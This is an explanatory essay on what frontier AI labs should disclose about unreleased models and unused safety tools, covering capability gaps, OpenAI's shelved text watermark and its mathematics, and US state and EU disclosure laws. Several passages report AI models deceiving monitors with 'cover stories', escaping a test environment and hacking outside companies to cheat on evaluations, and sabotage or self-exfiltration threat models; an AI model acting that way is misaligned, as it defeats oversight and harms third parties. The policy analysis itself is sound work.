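# What AI Labs Should Be Required to Disclose About Unreleased Capabilities and Unused Safety Tools

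## What AI labs know that outsiders do not

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The companies that build them, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, use them internally before anyone else can. Staff use them to write code, run experiments and do a growing share of the work of building the next model. For weeks or months, and sometimes indefinitely, a lab knows what a model can do while customers, governments and rival companies do not. Labs also build tools to reduce harm from AI, some of which are never used. As of December 2026, there is no settled answer on how much of this labs should have to disclose, to whom and when.

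The gap between private and public models has become large enough to worry the people who work on them. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article, drew on more than two dozen sources, who said that both companies had unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones and had struggled to make them safe enough to release. The sources also described a debate over whether to keep future frontier models inside the companies for good or stop training new ones. The sources are anonymous and the article gives no measurements, but some of the evidence is public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude, the company's model, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had resisted mathematicians for more than 150 years. Outsiders can infer from such a result that a stronger model exists, but they can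 learn little else about it.

### From training to release

A lab first trains a model on a very large body of text, then improves it through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. The lab saves snapshots of the model during training, and staff can try them before the final version exists.

Internal deployment begins when staff use a model for the lab's own work. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, describes weeks or months of safety testing, evaluation and iteration at this stage. An outside evaluator may also get access. Before Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, METR (2026), a research organisation that assesses dangerous abilities in AI models, received the model's scores on 212 benchmarks (standardised tests), answers to a questionnaire, an interview with an Anthropic employee,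 and ten working days of access to the model.

Turning an internal model into a public product takes considerable work. The podcaster Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, lists filters against misuse, user interfaces, secure arrangements with cloud companies, legal review, and extra training for tasks that customers need but AI researchers mostly don't, such as designing slides. A lab can also stop short of a public release and give access only to chosen partners.

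Two kinds of document come out of this process. A system card accompanies a particular model and describes its tests, abilities and risks. It arrives when the lab presents the model to the outside world, so a model that stays inside may never get one. A risk report is a periodic account of the risks from all of a lab's models, including those that only staff can use. Anthropic wrote one for February 2026, which METR (2026) reviewed in May, and another for August. The August report covers the models that Anthropic had as of 15 July, and it exists in a redacted public version and a fuller private one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out on 5 November, nearly four months after the date of the models it discusses. (R&D is research and development.)

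### How large the gap is

The capability gap is the difference in ability between a lab's best internal model and its best public one on the same date. The simplest evidence for it is how long a lab has a model before the public does. According to Maheshwari and colleagues, Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview, a model with advanced skill at cyberattacks, for at least six weeks before the company announced it. Anthropic still withheld Mythos from the general public after the announcement, and the essay *Beware delaying public deployment* put the delay at four months "and counting".

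Weeks are a poor measure of ability, however, since a model two months ahead may be slightly better or very much better. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe*, put the difference in points on AECI, which is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The research group Epoch AI designed the original index to get round a weakness of single benchmarks: once every good model scores close to full marks, the test no longer separates them. The index pools many benchmarks. It assigns each model $m$ a capability $C_m$, and each benchmark $b$ a difficulty $D_b$ and a steepness $a_b$, choosing the values that best reproduce the scores that models actually got:

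$$\text{score}(m,b) \approx \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score about 50% on it. Because the benchmarks overlap, Epoch can place a model on the scale without testing it on every one. Epoch fixed the scale's arbitrary units by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a chart of public models and internal snapshots, with each snapshot dated from the day when most Anthropic employees could use it. Brinton used the chart to calculate the daily gap between internal and public capability, which averaged about 5 points from late February, when an early Mythos Preview appears, to late September, when a snapshot labelled only "Model 4" appears. In June the US government placed export controls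 on two newly released models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic took them offline, as Techdirt's *The VCs Who Screamed That Biden Would Kill Powerful AI Models* (2026) recounts. The average rises to 5.4 points after accounting for the time when the public could not use Fable. Brinton cited the figure to support a proposal that labs do their research only with models they have released.

Five points on AECI would be three to four months of progress at the pace of 2024 and 2025, assuming AECI keeps Epoch's units. The 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 took about thirteen and a half months, or roughly 1.5 points a month. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's estimate that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At that speed, 5 points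 would take a little under two months, which fits reasonably well with the six weeks or more for Mythos Preview.

The estimate still calls for some caution because it covers only one company over seven months. It leaves out any period when only a small team had a snapshot, so it probably understates how far ahead the best-informed people at Anthropic were. It also does not measure danger, since two models with the same pooled benchmark score could differ a good deal in their ability to break into computers.

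The gap also affects how fast outsiders think AI is progressing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone who looks only at the public models on METR's chart can see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) That reading no longer fits the data once the internal models are added. A government that relied on public releases to estimate how much time it had would have been wrong.

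Patel expects the gap to grow, partly because it is roughly the delay before release multiplied by the rate of progress. If progress doubles and the delay stays the same, the gap doubles, whatever the labs intend. Patel also expects the delay to lengthen, because preparing a product slows down research, and a lab that believes it is close to far more powerful AI has less to gain from selling the current version. *Beware delaying public deployment* warns that holding a model back for safety also widens the gap unless research inside the lab slows down. These are forecasts, and labs still need revenue, which gives them a reason to keep releasing models.

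### Why internal use can be risky

A capability gap matters for safety because customers are not the only source of danger from an AI model, as METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) explains. Someone may steal the model's weights, the numbers produced by training, which are all a thief needs to run it. Employees may secretly misuse a powerful model. The model itself may pursue goals that nobody intended, for example by sabotaging research or copying its own weights to outside computers. Testing a model just before release does little to prevent any of this. Even if a lab stops using a model, the risk of theft remains as long as the lab keeps the weights.

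This was mostly argument when METR made it, but in 2026 there were incidents to support it. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) describes how OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on an internal evaluation. OpenAI said it had deliberately left its safeguards off for the test, and its monitoring failed to flag what the models were doing. Anthropic's Claude models hacked three companies during testing, again without the monitoring and filters that the company applies to public versions. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters that the evaluations labs publish may not represent the conditions in which they use their models. This is a serious problem for disclosure, because readers may learn rather little about a model inside the lab from an accurate account of the same model with its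 safeguards on.

None of this shows that internal use is usually dangerous. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, although it thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Secrecy also reduces the risk of theft a little, because thieves are less likely to target a model they haven't heard of. But the companies do not claim that keeping a model internal removes the risk, and an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

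### Capabilities, models and safety tools

A lab can sell a model and still hold back something the model can do. For example, developers train image generators to refuse certain requests and add filters, but a "helpful-only" version, trained to do what the user asks, could produce photorealistic pictures of almost anything. METR argues that people who know such a capability exists can be suitably distrustful of images, while people who don't may fall for fakes. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski et al., 2025) recommends that companies test for dangerous capabilities before and after adding safety measures and report both results, which would show what the model can do and how well the measures contain it.

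A lab can also hold back a whole model. According to Mills's sources, many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic doubt that their companies can safely release their strongest internal models. The sources describe models that hide their reasoning altogether or write a deceptive "cover story" to satisfy the people monitoring them.

Google released Gemini 4 Argon only 13 days after announcing that it would withhold the model from the public for the time being. On 30 September, the day of that announcement, it gave access to a small group of cybersecurity partners (Digital Journal, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). It planned to widen access once it was satisfied that the model was robust enough (Schenck, *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). On 13 October, it announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers (Kavukcuoglu,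 *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). The 13 days exclude any internal use before the first announcement.

A lab can withhold a model without concealing it. Google publicly announced Argon but let almost no one use it. A disclosure rule could require a lab to report that a model exists and what it can do without requiring the lab to give anyone access.

OpenAI built a watermark for identifying text from ChatGPT but did not deploy it. Withholding a dangerous capability may protect people, but they lose protection when a lab withholds a safety tool that works. A lab can still have good reason to withhold a tool if it works badly, does harm of its own, or would stop working once people knew how to evade it.

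### Who could be told, and when

Anything a lab publishes also reaches its rivals. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence in METR's October assessment, saying the redactions removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". An auditor can see more if it agrees to publish less. METR drafted its own summaries of the Mythos models, but Anthropic could review and edit the text. A regulator can have legal powers that an auditor lacks, including the power to demand an answer. Maheshwari and colleagues would divide a single risk report between audiences, with signs of threats from a lab's own employees going mainly to regulators in confidence. But it might sometimes be most useful to tell rival labs, since those running similar models need to know when another lab finds a hole in its monitoring.

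Labs can disclose useful information without describing a particular model. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public see how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how a lab divides its computing power. Such figures could show that AI development is accelerating while giving rivals little to copy, but they would not reveal whether a new model could write working cyberattacks.

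A lab can forecast a model's abilities before training it. METR wants labs to do this, and then to test for dangerous abilities before using the model widely inside the company. Maheshwari and colleagues call for a risk report whenever a substantially more capable or riskier model goes into internal use. Reports at fixed intervals are easier to schedule, but a new model can arrive the day after a reporting period ends. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested a waiting period during which a lab could not use a newly trained model to help develop a more capable one. By Patel's account, the wait would initially last 60 to 90 days. That would give a regulator or auditor time to read a report before the lab used the model to develop its successor.

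Disclosure at release is the easiest rule to enforce, but the information is old by then. METR (2026) had concluded by 23 September that Mythos 5.2 was "a substantial step above" Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. It published that conclusion 47 days later, on 9 November.

All of these moments are tied to a model. A shelved safety tool has no release date, and a lab can leave it unused without ever formally deciding to, so a rule that counts disclosure deadlines from the date a model goes into use would not cover it.

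## Safety tools that were built and not used

The best-documented shelved safety tool is OpenAI's watermark for text. A text watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's choice of words. Readers can't see it, but anyone with the right secret key can test whether a passage probably came from that model. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, designed the watermark while on leave at OpenAI. In a November 2022 talk, *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, he said that an OpenAI engineer had already built a working prototype. OpenAI did not release the watermark until October 2026.

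The Wall Street Journal revealed how far the project had got on 4 August 2024, citing internal documents and people familiar with the matter. Daily Nous' *OpenAI Has Kept Secret an Accurate ChatGPT Detector for Two Years* (2024) quotes the main passages. Staff had debated the tool for roughly two years. It had been ready for about a year, and one person said that releasing it was "just a matter of pressing a button."

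### How the watermark works

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, and the models of 2022 used about 100,000 of them. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token, and the company's server then draws one at random according to those probabilities.

Aaronson left the probabilities alone and replaced the random draw with one that only looks random. A mathematical function takes the secret key and the last few tokens, and produces a number $r_i$ between 0 and 1 for each candidate token $i$. These numbers look random to anyone without the key, but anyone who has it can recalculate them later.

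If several tokens are equally likely, the server simply picks the one with the highest number. Usually the probabilities differ, and the rule has to favour likelier tokens by the right amount. In the version that Aaronson discussed in a podcast interview with Filan (2023), a token with probability $p_i$ competes with the value

$$r_i^{1/p_i}$$

and the server picks the token with the highest value. Suppose a model has written "The weather today is" and gives "warm" a probability of 0.8 and "mild" a probability of 0.2. The key produces 0.5 for "warm" and 0.6 for "mild". The values are then $0.5^{1.25} \approx 0.42$ and $0.6^{5} \approx 0.08$, so the server picks "warm" even though its number was lower. If the number for "mild" had been 0.9, its value would have been 0.59 and it would have won.

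Over many different contexts, "warm" is still chosen exactly 80% of the time. The quantity $-\ln(r_i)/p_i$ behaves like a random waiting time with an average of $1/p_i$, and picking the highest value is the same as picking the shortest wait. Each candidate's chance of having the shortest wait is proportional to its rate, $p_i$, so the watermark doesn't make the model favour odd words.

To test a passage, the holder of the key calculates the number $r_t$ for each token that actually appears in it. A human writer knows nothing about the key, so the numbers for human text fall evenly between 0 and 1. In watermarked text they tend to be high. The detector adds them up in a way that gives extra weight to numbers close to 1:

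$$S=\sum_{t=1}^{n}-\ln(1-r_t)$$

Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, give a score for the watermark that OpenAI eventually adopted. Each token in unmarked text adds 1 to the score on average. Under Aaronson's rule, a token that had a probability of one half adds 1.5 on average, and one with a probability of one quarter adds about 2.1. A token that the model was certain to choose adds only 1, the same as in unmarked text. A list of the first hundred prime numbers therefore can't carry a watermark, because the model has no choices to make.

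A longer text is easier to identify because the signal grows faster than the noise. Take a text in which every token was an even choice between two options:

| Tokens | Average score, unmarked | Standard deviation, unmarked | Average score, marked | Gap, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 | 5 | 37.5 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 10 | 150 | 5 |
| 400 | 400 | 20 | 600 | 10 |

The gap between the average scores of marked and unmarked passages is proportional to the length $n$, but the random variation grows only with $\sqrt{n}$. To flag 1% of unmarked passages by mistake, the company has to set the threshold at about 38 for 25 tokens, which catches a little under half of the marked passages. At 100 tokens the threshold is about 125, which catches about 99%. Real text needs more tokens, since many words are nearly certain given what came before. In Aaronson's tests a few hundred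 tokens seemed to be enough.

OpenAI could instead have stored everything ChatGPT wrote and searched it for a suspect passage. Aaronson objected on privacy grounds, because answering such searches might reveal how other people had been using the model.

### Why OpenAI held it back

According to the internal documents, the watermark was 99.9% effective "when enough new text is created by ChatGPT". The figure is hard to use unless we know how much text is enough. A 99.9% success rate on 2,000 words would be weak evidence that the watermark works on a short homework answer, and no evidence that it works on one a student had edited. It is also unclear whether 99.9% is the share of watermarked texts that the detector catches or the share of unmarked texts that it correctly clears. Even if the detector wrongly flagged only 0.1% of human writing, a million honest essays would lead to a thousand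 false accusations.

OpenAI commissioned two surveys in April 2023, according to Wall Street Journal reporting quoted in Willison (2024). In the first, people worldwide supported an AI detection tool by four to one. In the second, 69% of ChatGPT users believed that such technology would lead to false accusations, and nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a rival didn't.

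On the day of the Journal's report, OpenAI updated its *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024) to confirm that the tool existed. It called the method "highly accurate" and said it could survive small edits. But users could remove the mark by translating the text, rewording it with another model, or asking ChatGPT to put a special character between every two words and then deleting the characters. OpenAI worried that a watermark could stigmatise people who use AI to help them write in a second language. It also pointed out that even a low rate of false positives adds up over a very large volume of text, and said it had prioritised images and audio, which it considered riskier. The update didn't mention losing customers. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Reportedly Hesitant to Release ChatGPT Detection Tool* adds the concern that wide access to the detector could let someone work out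 the watermarking technique.

The tool's weakness against translation and rewording is a real technical problem, which Aaronson had described publicly in 2022. It makes the tool less effective against determined cheats or propagandists, although many students would never bother to evade detection. False positives are also a technical problem, but OpenAI could have reduced them by raising the threshold or refusing to judge short passages. The risk to second-language writers depends mostly on who can use the detector and what they do with the result. The Decoder's *OpenAI has a "highly accurate" ChatGPT text detector, but won't release it* (2024) reports that OpenAI staff had discussed giving the detector only to educators or to companies that help schools spot plagiarism.

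The commercial fear of losing users probably mattered a great deal. Aaronson, who worked at OpenAI, later wrote in *Theory and AI Alignment* that the company never deployed his method partly because it feared customers would hate watermarking and leave for a competitor. The survey asked users what they would do if a rival had no watermark, so this fear is specific to one company acting alone, and a law that covered every company would remove much of the problem. Willison argued in 2024 that the technical and commercial objections reinforce each other, because while good models without watermarks are available, a determined cheat can switch to one, and the company with the watermark loses the customer without preventing the cheating.

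OpenAI's silence about the results is harder to excuse. Aaronson had made the basic method public in his lecture and said he was excited to share the details soon, but OpenAI had still not presented the work by August 2024. It kept private the accuracy figures, the surveys and the fact that the tool was ready. The figures would have been useful to EU legislators, who settled the terms of the AI Act in December 2023, including a duty to mark AI-generated text. According to The Decoder's summary, OpenAI staff agreed in June 2024 to look at less controversial alternatives and wanted a plan by the autumn for influencing public opinion and legislation.

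### Google's choice and the new rules

Google, by contrast, deployed a similar watermark, called SynthID. It published a paper on a version for text in October 2024, as Axios' *AI expert Scott Aaronson on fighting plagiarism* (2025) notes. It put SynthID into Gemini before any EU duty applied and released an open-source version, according to InfoQ (2026). Aaronson called SynthID "extremely similar" to his proposal, and it has the same basic weakness, which is that translation can remove the mark. Gemini has remained one of the leading AI products, so a company can use a watermark and stay competitive, although many users may not have known about the watermark.

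This helped teachers less than they might have hoped, because almost nobody can check for the watermark. Google requires people to apply for access to the detector and, by Aaronson's account, has been "stingy" with approvals.

OpenAI then changed its position because of the law. Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires companies to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a form that machines can detect. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, as CADE's *EU begins enforcing AI Act transparency rules* reports. Anthropic announced a watermark for Claude that month, built on SynthID, and OpenAI announced its own, textGrain, on 5 October. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) presented textGrain as a response to the Act and still described text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations.

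Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, describes a limited launch. OpenAI planned to watermark eligible text from ChatGPT and Codex, its coding product, for users in the EU. Business customers who build on its models can turn on the watermark anywhere in the world, but it is off by default. Only approved researchers and expert organisations can use the text detector, although OpenAI lets the public check images and audio.

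California's AI Transparency Act requires large providers to mark images, video and audio and to offer the public a free detection tool, but it doesn't cover text. OpenAI therefore doesn't watermark text by default for users in California, although it has a working text watermark and uses it in Europe. The legislature postponed the Act's start to 2 August 2026, the same day the EU duty begins.

TextGrain's key only shifts the odds of the next word, whereas in Aaronson's design the key and the preceding words determine it completely, so a repeated prompt tends to produce the same answer. TextGrain's lead author, Xiang Li, gave an example in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*, a China Science Daily article (樊, 2026). If "warm" and "cold" are equally likely, half of the keys might raise the chance of "warm" to 70% and the other half might lower it to 30%. The average across keys is still 50%, and the choice is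 partly random under any key.

The performance of OpenAI's detector depends heavily on a text's length, subject and editing. When set to flag 1% of unmarked passages, it found about 80% of marked 200-token passages on psychology and about 95% of 400-token ones. It did substantially worse on mathematics. In a test on 400-token texts, replacing 10% of the words with synonyms cut the detection rate from 92% to 66%, and replacing 25% cut it to 17%.

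Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee proved that no detector can find textGrain's watermark in some edited texts where Aaronson's would still be detectable. Suppose a text has $n$ tokens, the watermark survives editing in a fraction of about $n^{-p}$ of them, and the model's uncertainty about each token is about $n^{-q}$. A larger $p$ means heavier editing, and a larger $q$ means more predictable text. In long texts, Aaronson's watermark is detectable when $2p+q<1$, but the basic form of textGrain is detectable only when $2p+2q<1$. With $p=0.1$ and $q=0.5$, for instance, the sums are 0.7 and 1.2, so only Aaronson's watermark can be found. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee trace the loss to the way textGrain is built, with only a limited number of tilted sets of odds for each word. The freedom that textGrain leaves the model isn't the cause, since another watermark they describe leaves just as much freedom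 and is still detectable in a case where textGrain isn't.

OpenAI thus launched a watermark with the same kinds of weakness it had cited in 2024, and turned it on by default only where the law required one. This fits the view that technical flaws were not the main obstacle, but doesn't prove it, since a company can adopt a tool it thinks is nearly useless to obey the law. OpenAI's fear about customers also had some basis. When Anthropic announced its watermark, Daring Fireball's *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026) objected to letting a secret key influence word choice at all.

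### What counts as an unused safety tool

Little public information exists about other shelved tools, including for 2025 and 2026, but that is weak evidence of how many there are. A lab has no obvious reason to announce that it has shelved a safety tool, and most of what outsiders know about OpenAI's watermark before 2026 comes from leaked documents. A disclosure rule would have to make labs report cases that nobody has leaked, so how it defines a shelved tool matters a good deal.

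An unused safety tool is a method for reducing harm from AI that a lab has built and tested but not put into use. OpenAI's watermark met this definition by about mid-2023, when it was ready for release. It is less clear whether the definition still applies after October 2026. OpenAI has never deployed Aaronson's version, but it would be pointless to make labs report every design they have replaced. It is more useful to know whether a lab can mark its text, and for which users it does so.

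A tool that was dropped because it failed also counts as "built and not used". In January 2023 OpenAI launched a detector that was meant to recognise AI writing from its style rather than from a watermark (O'Brien and Gecker, 2023, *ChatGPT just created a new tool to catch students trying to cheat*). The tool was unreliable, and OpenAI took it offline that summer. Labs need not be made to justify dropping a tool that doesn't work, since nobody loses protection, but they should still report what they tried and how it failed.

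Some tools are in use, but only inside the lab. A company might monitor its own AI agents for sabotage with a program that it never offers to customers, although other people might benefit from it. In the 2026 incidents in which OpenAI and Anthropic models broke into other companies' systems during tests, by contrast, the labs had safeguards for their public models but were not applying them to the models under test. A lab could truthfully list those safeguards as "in use". A report therefore has to state where each tool runs and who can use it, which would also reveal the restrictions on Google's and OpenAI's text detectors.

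Labs should have to disclose safety tools even if they dropped them because of cost. Cost is sometimes a good reason not to use a tool, but the tool still exists. An exemption for cost would cover nearly every unused tool, because losing customers also costs money. It would have covered OpenAI's watermark, and a safer cigarette that a tobacco company shelved to protect sales of its other brands. Instead of being exempt, the lab should give its estimate of the cost. The computing cost of watermarks seems to be small. InfoQ reports that Claude's watermark adds no delay and doesn't change the price.

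Research is the hardest case because a lab can call almost anything unfinished. In August 2024 OpenAI was also looking at attaching metadata to text, in the form of a signed record of its origin, and said it was too early to tell how well this would work. That was clearly research, as was Aaronson's 2022 suggestion of a hidden off-switch inside a model, which nobody had yet tried. But an OpenAI spokesperson also described the watermark as a method "we're developing", although the Journal's sources said it had been ready for a year. OpenAI had already measured the watermark's accuracy and asked users how they would react to it.

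The lab's own label is therefore a poor test. A better test would be what the lab has done. If it has tested a tool on a model that it sells or uses, and the tool did what the lab wanted, the tool is no longer just research. Early ideas would stay private under this test, and a lab couldn't hide a finished tool by continuing to tinker with it. People would still argue about borderline results, particularly if the lab had never written down what would count as success.

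### Why failures matter to other labs

When one lab finds that a safety method doesn't work and tells nobody, another may spend months repeating the experiment. Worse, the second lab may get a positive result by chance and rely on it. Suppose five labs each test a useless method, and each test has a 5% chance of making it look effective. The chance that the method looks effective to at least one lab is $1-0.95^5$, or about 23%. If one lab gets that result and labs publish only their successes, everyone else will see the encouraging result and none of the four failures. Medicine has the same problem with drug trials, where it is called publication bias.

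OpenAI's failed detector is a small example of how reporting a failure can help. The company published the detector's low accuracy at launch. That December, the law firm Cravath (2023) cited the result in a guide to watermarking as evidence that watermarks were a better approach than trying to recognise AI writing by its style.

Openness about weaknesses can also lead to repairs. Within weeks of textGrain's release, Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee showed that OpenAI's published way of adding up the scores is not always the best, and proposed a detector that does better on the same scores. In December, the French AI company Mistral released a watermark that returns to Aaronson's selection rule and uses several sets of keys to restore variety. Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca* reports detecting 91–95% of marked 256-token passages with a target of one false alarm per thousand, which was better than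 textGrain and SynthID in the company's own comparison. Neither project required OpenAI to reveal its secret key.

However, if a lab reports only that a method failed, other labs might give up on it too early. The lab may have implemented a good method badly or tested it on a weak model, so other labs need enough detail about the test to judge for themselves. Publishing that detail is risky for some tools. OpenAI gave away little by admitting that translation removes a watermark, since anyone could have guessed it, but a lab that described exactly which kinds of sabotage its monitor misses would help anyone trying to evade the monitor.

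## What current law makes labs disclose

Three American states and the European Union have passed laws that make the largest AI companies report on their models. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's AI Act has covered general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce those rules since August 2026. All four laws require the most disclosure when a lab releases a model, and much less for a model that only the lab's staff can use. None of them would have made OpenAI disclose its unused watermark.

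### California

SB 53 covers any company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than $10^{26}$ computing operations, a total that includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most of the duties and all of the fines apply to "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the full text.

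A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. The Act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The framework must address internal use, including the risk that a model evades human oversight, and explain how the developer protects unreleased weights from theft. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days.

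The state sets almost no safety standards of its own, but it can fine a company for breaking the framework that the company published, which gives companies some reason to promise little in their frameworks.

The duty to report on a particular model begins when the company "deploys" it by making it available to a third party. Giving an outside evaluator access doesn't count. By the day of release, the company must publish a transparency report, which can be a system card. The report must include basic facts such as the model's intended uses and the restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, and explain how much outside evaluators were involved.

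Every three months, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use of its models. The developer can choose another reasonable schedule if it notifies the office in writing. The office must keep the summaries confidential, and the public can't obtain them through a records request.

Companies must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Few incidents count as critical. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. A harmless incident counts only if a model deceived the company to get round its controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows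 a materially higher catastrophic risk. A lab therefore wouldn't have to report a break-in like those during OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests in 2026 unless it injured someone, caused catastrophic damage or involved such deception.

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the bill's sponsors weakened it to meet opponents' concerns. They cut the maximum fine from $10 million, dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, and removed risk assessments of internal models from the public disclosure rules.

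### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and the legislature then repealed and replaced its main text. The final version, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, follows SB 53 closely. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) shows that the two laws have the same thresholds for computation and revenue. They also require the same public report at release and the same quarterly summary of internal risk assessments. New York's summaries go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, according to a law firm's guide, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

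New York is stricter in several ways. A company must report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has occurred. It can send summaries on a different schedule only if the office agrees. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Before it can develop or operate a frontier model in the state, a large developer must also file a disclosure statement naming its owners and contacts, and it must file again every two years. The statement doesn't have to list the company's models.

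RAISE has no whistleblower protections of its own. It also applies only to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York, so a lab could keep an internal model outside the Act by developing and running it entirely elsewhere.

Illinois went further than California and New York when its governor signed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that Illinois was the first state to require yearly independent audits. The act also has New York's 72-hour deadline and fines, California's whistleblower protections, and a disclosure statement that companies renew every year.

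Illinois's frontier AI safety law requires companies to file disclosure statements from January 2027 but doesn't require a framework or an audit until January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law gives no separate start date for transparency reports or internal-use summaries, so those duties also appear to begin in 2027.

The auditor checks whether the company has kept to its framework and met its reporting duties, including the duty to send internal-use summaries. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor can see any material reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of published documents. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company publishes a redacted copy and sends one to the state. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the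 company may still redact it, so a private auditor could learn more about the company than the state does.

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three laws a de facto national standard because companies will release their models in all three states. That argument is fair for public reports, since one system card can satisfy all three states. It is weaker for internal-use summaries because a company can choose where its staff use a model.

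### The European Union

The AI Act's threshold is $10^{25}$ operations, a tenth of the American one, and it applies whatever the company's revenue. A company that has put such a model on the EU market must comply unless the Commission's AI Office grants it a waiver, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for lab staff (Kodama and Chen, 2026). The Act sets out duties in general terms, and a voluntary Code of Practice describes how to meet them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the Code's safety chapter. Meta declined, so it has to show by other means that it complies with the Act.

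The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) provides for two main documents. The first is a framework like California's, which the company sends unredacted to the AI Office within five business days of confirming it. Unlike the frameworks required by the American laws, it includes a forecast of when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of its models has reached. The forecast can be a range of dates or a probability distribution.

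The second document is a Model Report, which the company gives the AI Office by the time it puts a model on the market. It is far more detailed than an American transparency report. The company must include all evaluation results relevant to the model's risks, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The company also compares the model's risks when safeguards are in place with its risks when testers draw out its full abilities. It describes how it has used the model so far, including to develop other models, and how more advanced versions may differ. For its most capable models, the company updates the report at least every six months, with some exceptions.

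The public sees much less of this. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only as far as needed to assess or reduce the risks.

The EU's incident rules are broader than the American ones. Companies have 2 days to report serious disruption to critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. A lab whose model broke into another company's systems would probably have to report it within 5 days, even if nobody was hurt.

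Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. Under Article 101 of the Act, it can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
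| Computing threshold | $10^{26}$ | $10^{26}$ | $10^{26}$ | $10^{25}$ |
| Public report on a model | At release | At release | At release | Summary, if needed to manage risk |
| Confidential report | Internal-use summary every three months | Same | Same | Full Model Report at release |
| Incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days |
| Independent audit | No | No | Yearly from 2028 | No, but outside evaluation of most new models |
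| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million |

### Models that stay inside the lab

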